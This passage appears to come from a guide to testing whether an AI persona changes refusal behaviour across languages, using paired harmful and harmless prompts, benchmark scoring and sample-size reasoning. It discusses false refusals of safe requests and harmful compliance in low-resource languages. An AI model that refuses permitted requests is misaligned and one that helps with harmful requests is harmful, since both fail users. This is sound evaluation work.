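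Testers should run each prompt in every language the service offers, with no persona, with the intended persona and with an irrelevant one. For two languages, that makes 240 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 prompts or conversations. Testers should also run the questions about values with observer framing. The model should answer freely, as it would for a user, and the persona should go where it will be in the finished product, usually the system message.

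For the harmless requests, the developer can combine real user questions with an existing set such as XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts written to test for false refusals. For the harmful ones, the developer can follow the design of *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which pairs 100 English requests with Somali versions, across seven categories that include privacy, cybersecurity and self-harm. Because the requests are the same in both languages, a difference in refusals can't come from one language having easier prompts. Native speakers should check the translations.

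The label "not understood" matters most in languages with little training text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models replied to harmful requests when they had not used a tool. The smaller models refused in only 65.5% of their replies in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. Some of the other replies showed that the model couldn't understand the language or answer in it. Such a model looks safe, but a newer version that understands the language better may help with harmful requests.

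To score the replies to harmful requests, a developer can use the yes-or-no questions in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), such as whether the reply contains harmful information that someone could act on and whether it adds risks specific to the country. The second question especially matters for a local persona, which might supply local details that a general answer would lack. A language model can do the first round of scoring, but someone who speaks the language should read a sample, including replies marked as refusals.

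The developer should then compare the results prompt by prompt, separately for each language, using McNemar's test as for accuracy, because a persona that is safe in English could fail in Swahili without changing the average across languages much.

A model may give no harmful answers in a test of 100 harmful requests and still give some in use. If its true rate of harmful answers were 3%, it would pass all 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 requests with no harmful answers. Services that many people will use, or that deal with health or money, need the larger test.

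The developer can weigh any increase in false refusals against the better local answers, but should not release the persona as written if it makes the model more likely to help with harmful requests in any language. One option is to replace "You are a person from Bulgaria" with "The user lives in Bulgaria", which leaves the model in its role as an assistant, and rerun the whole set.
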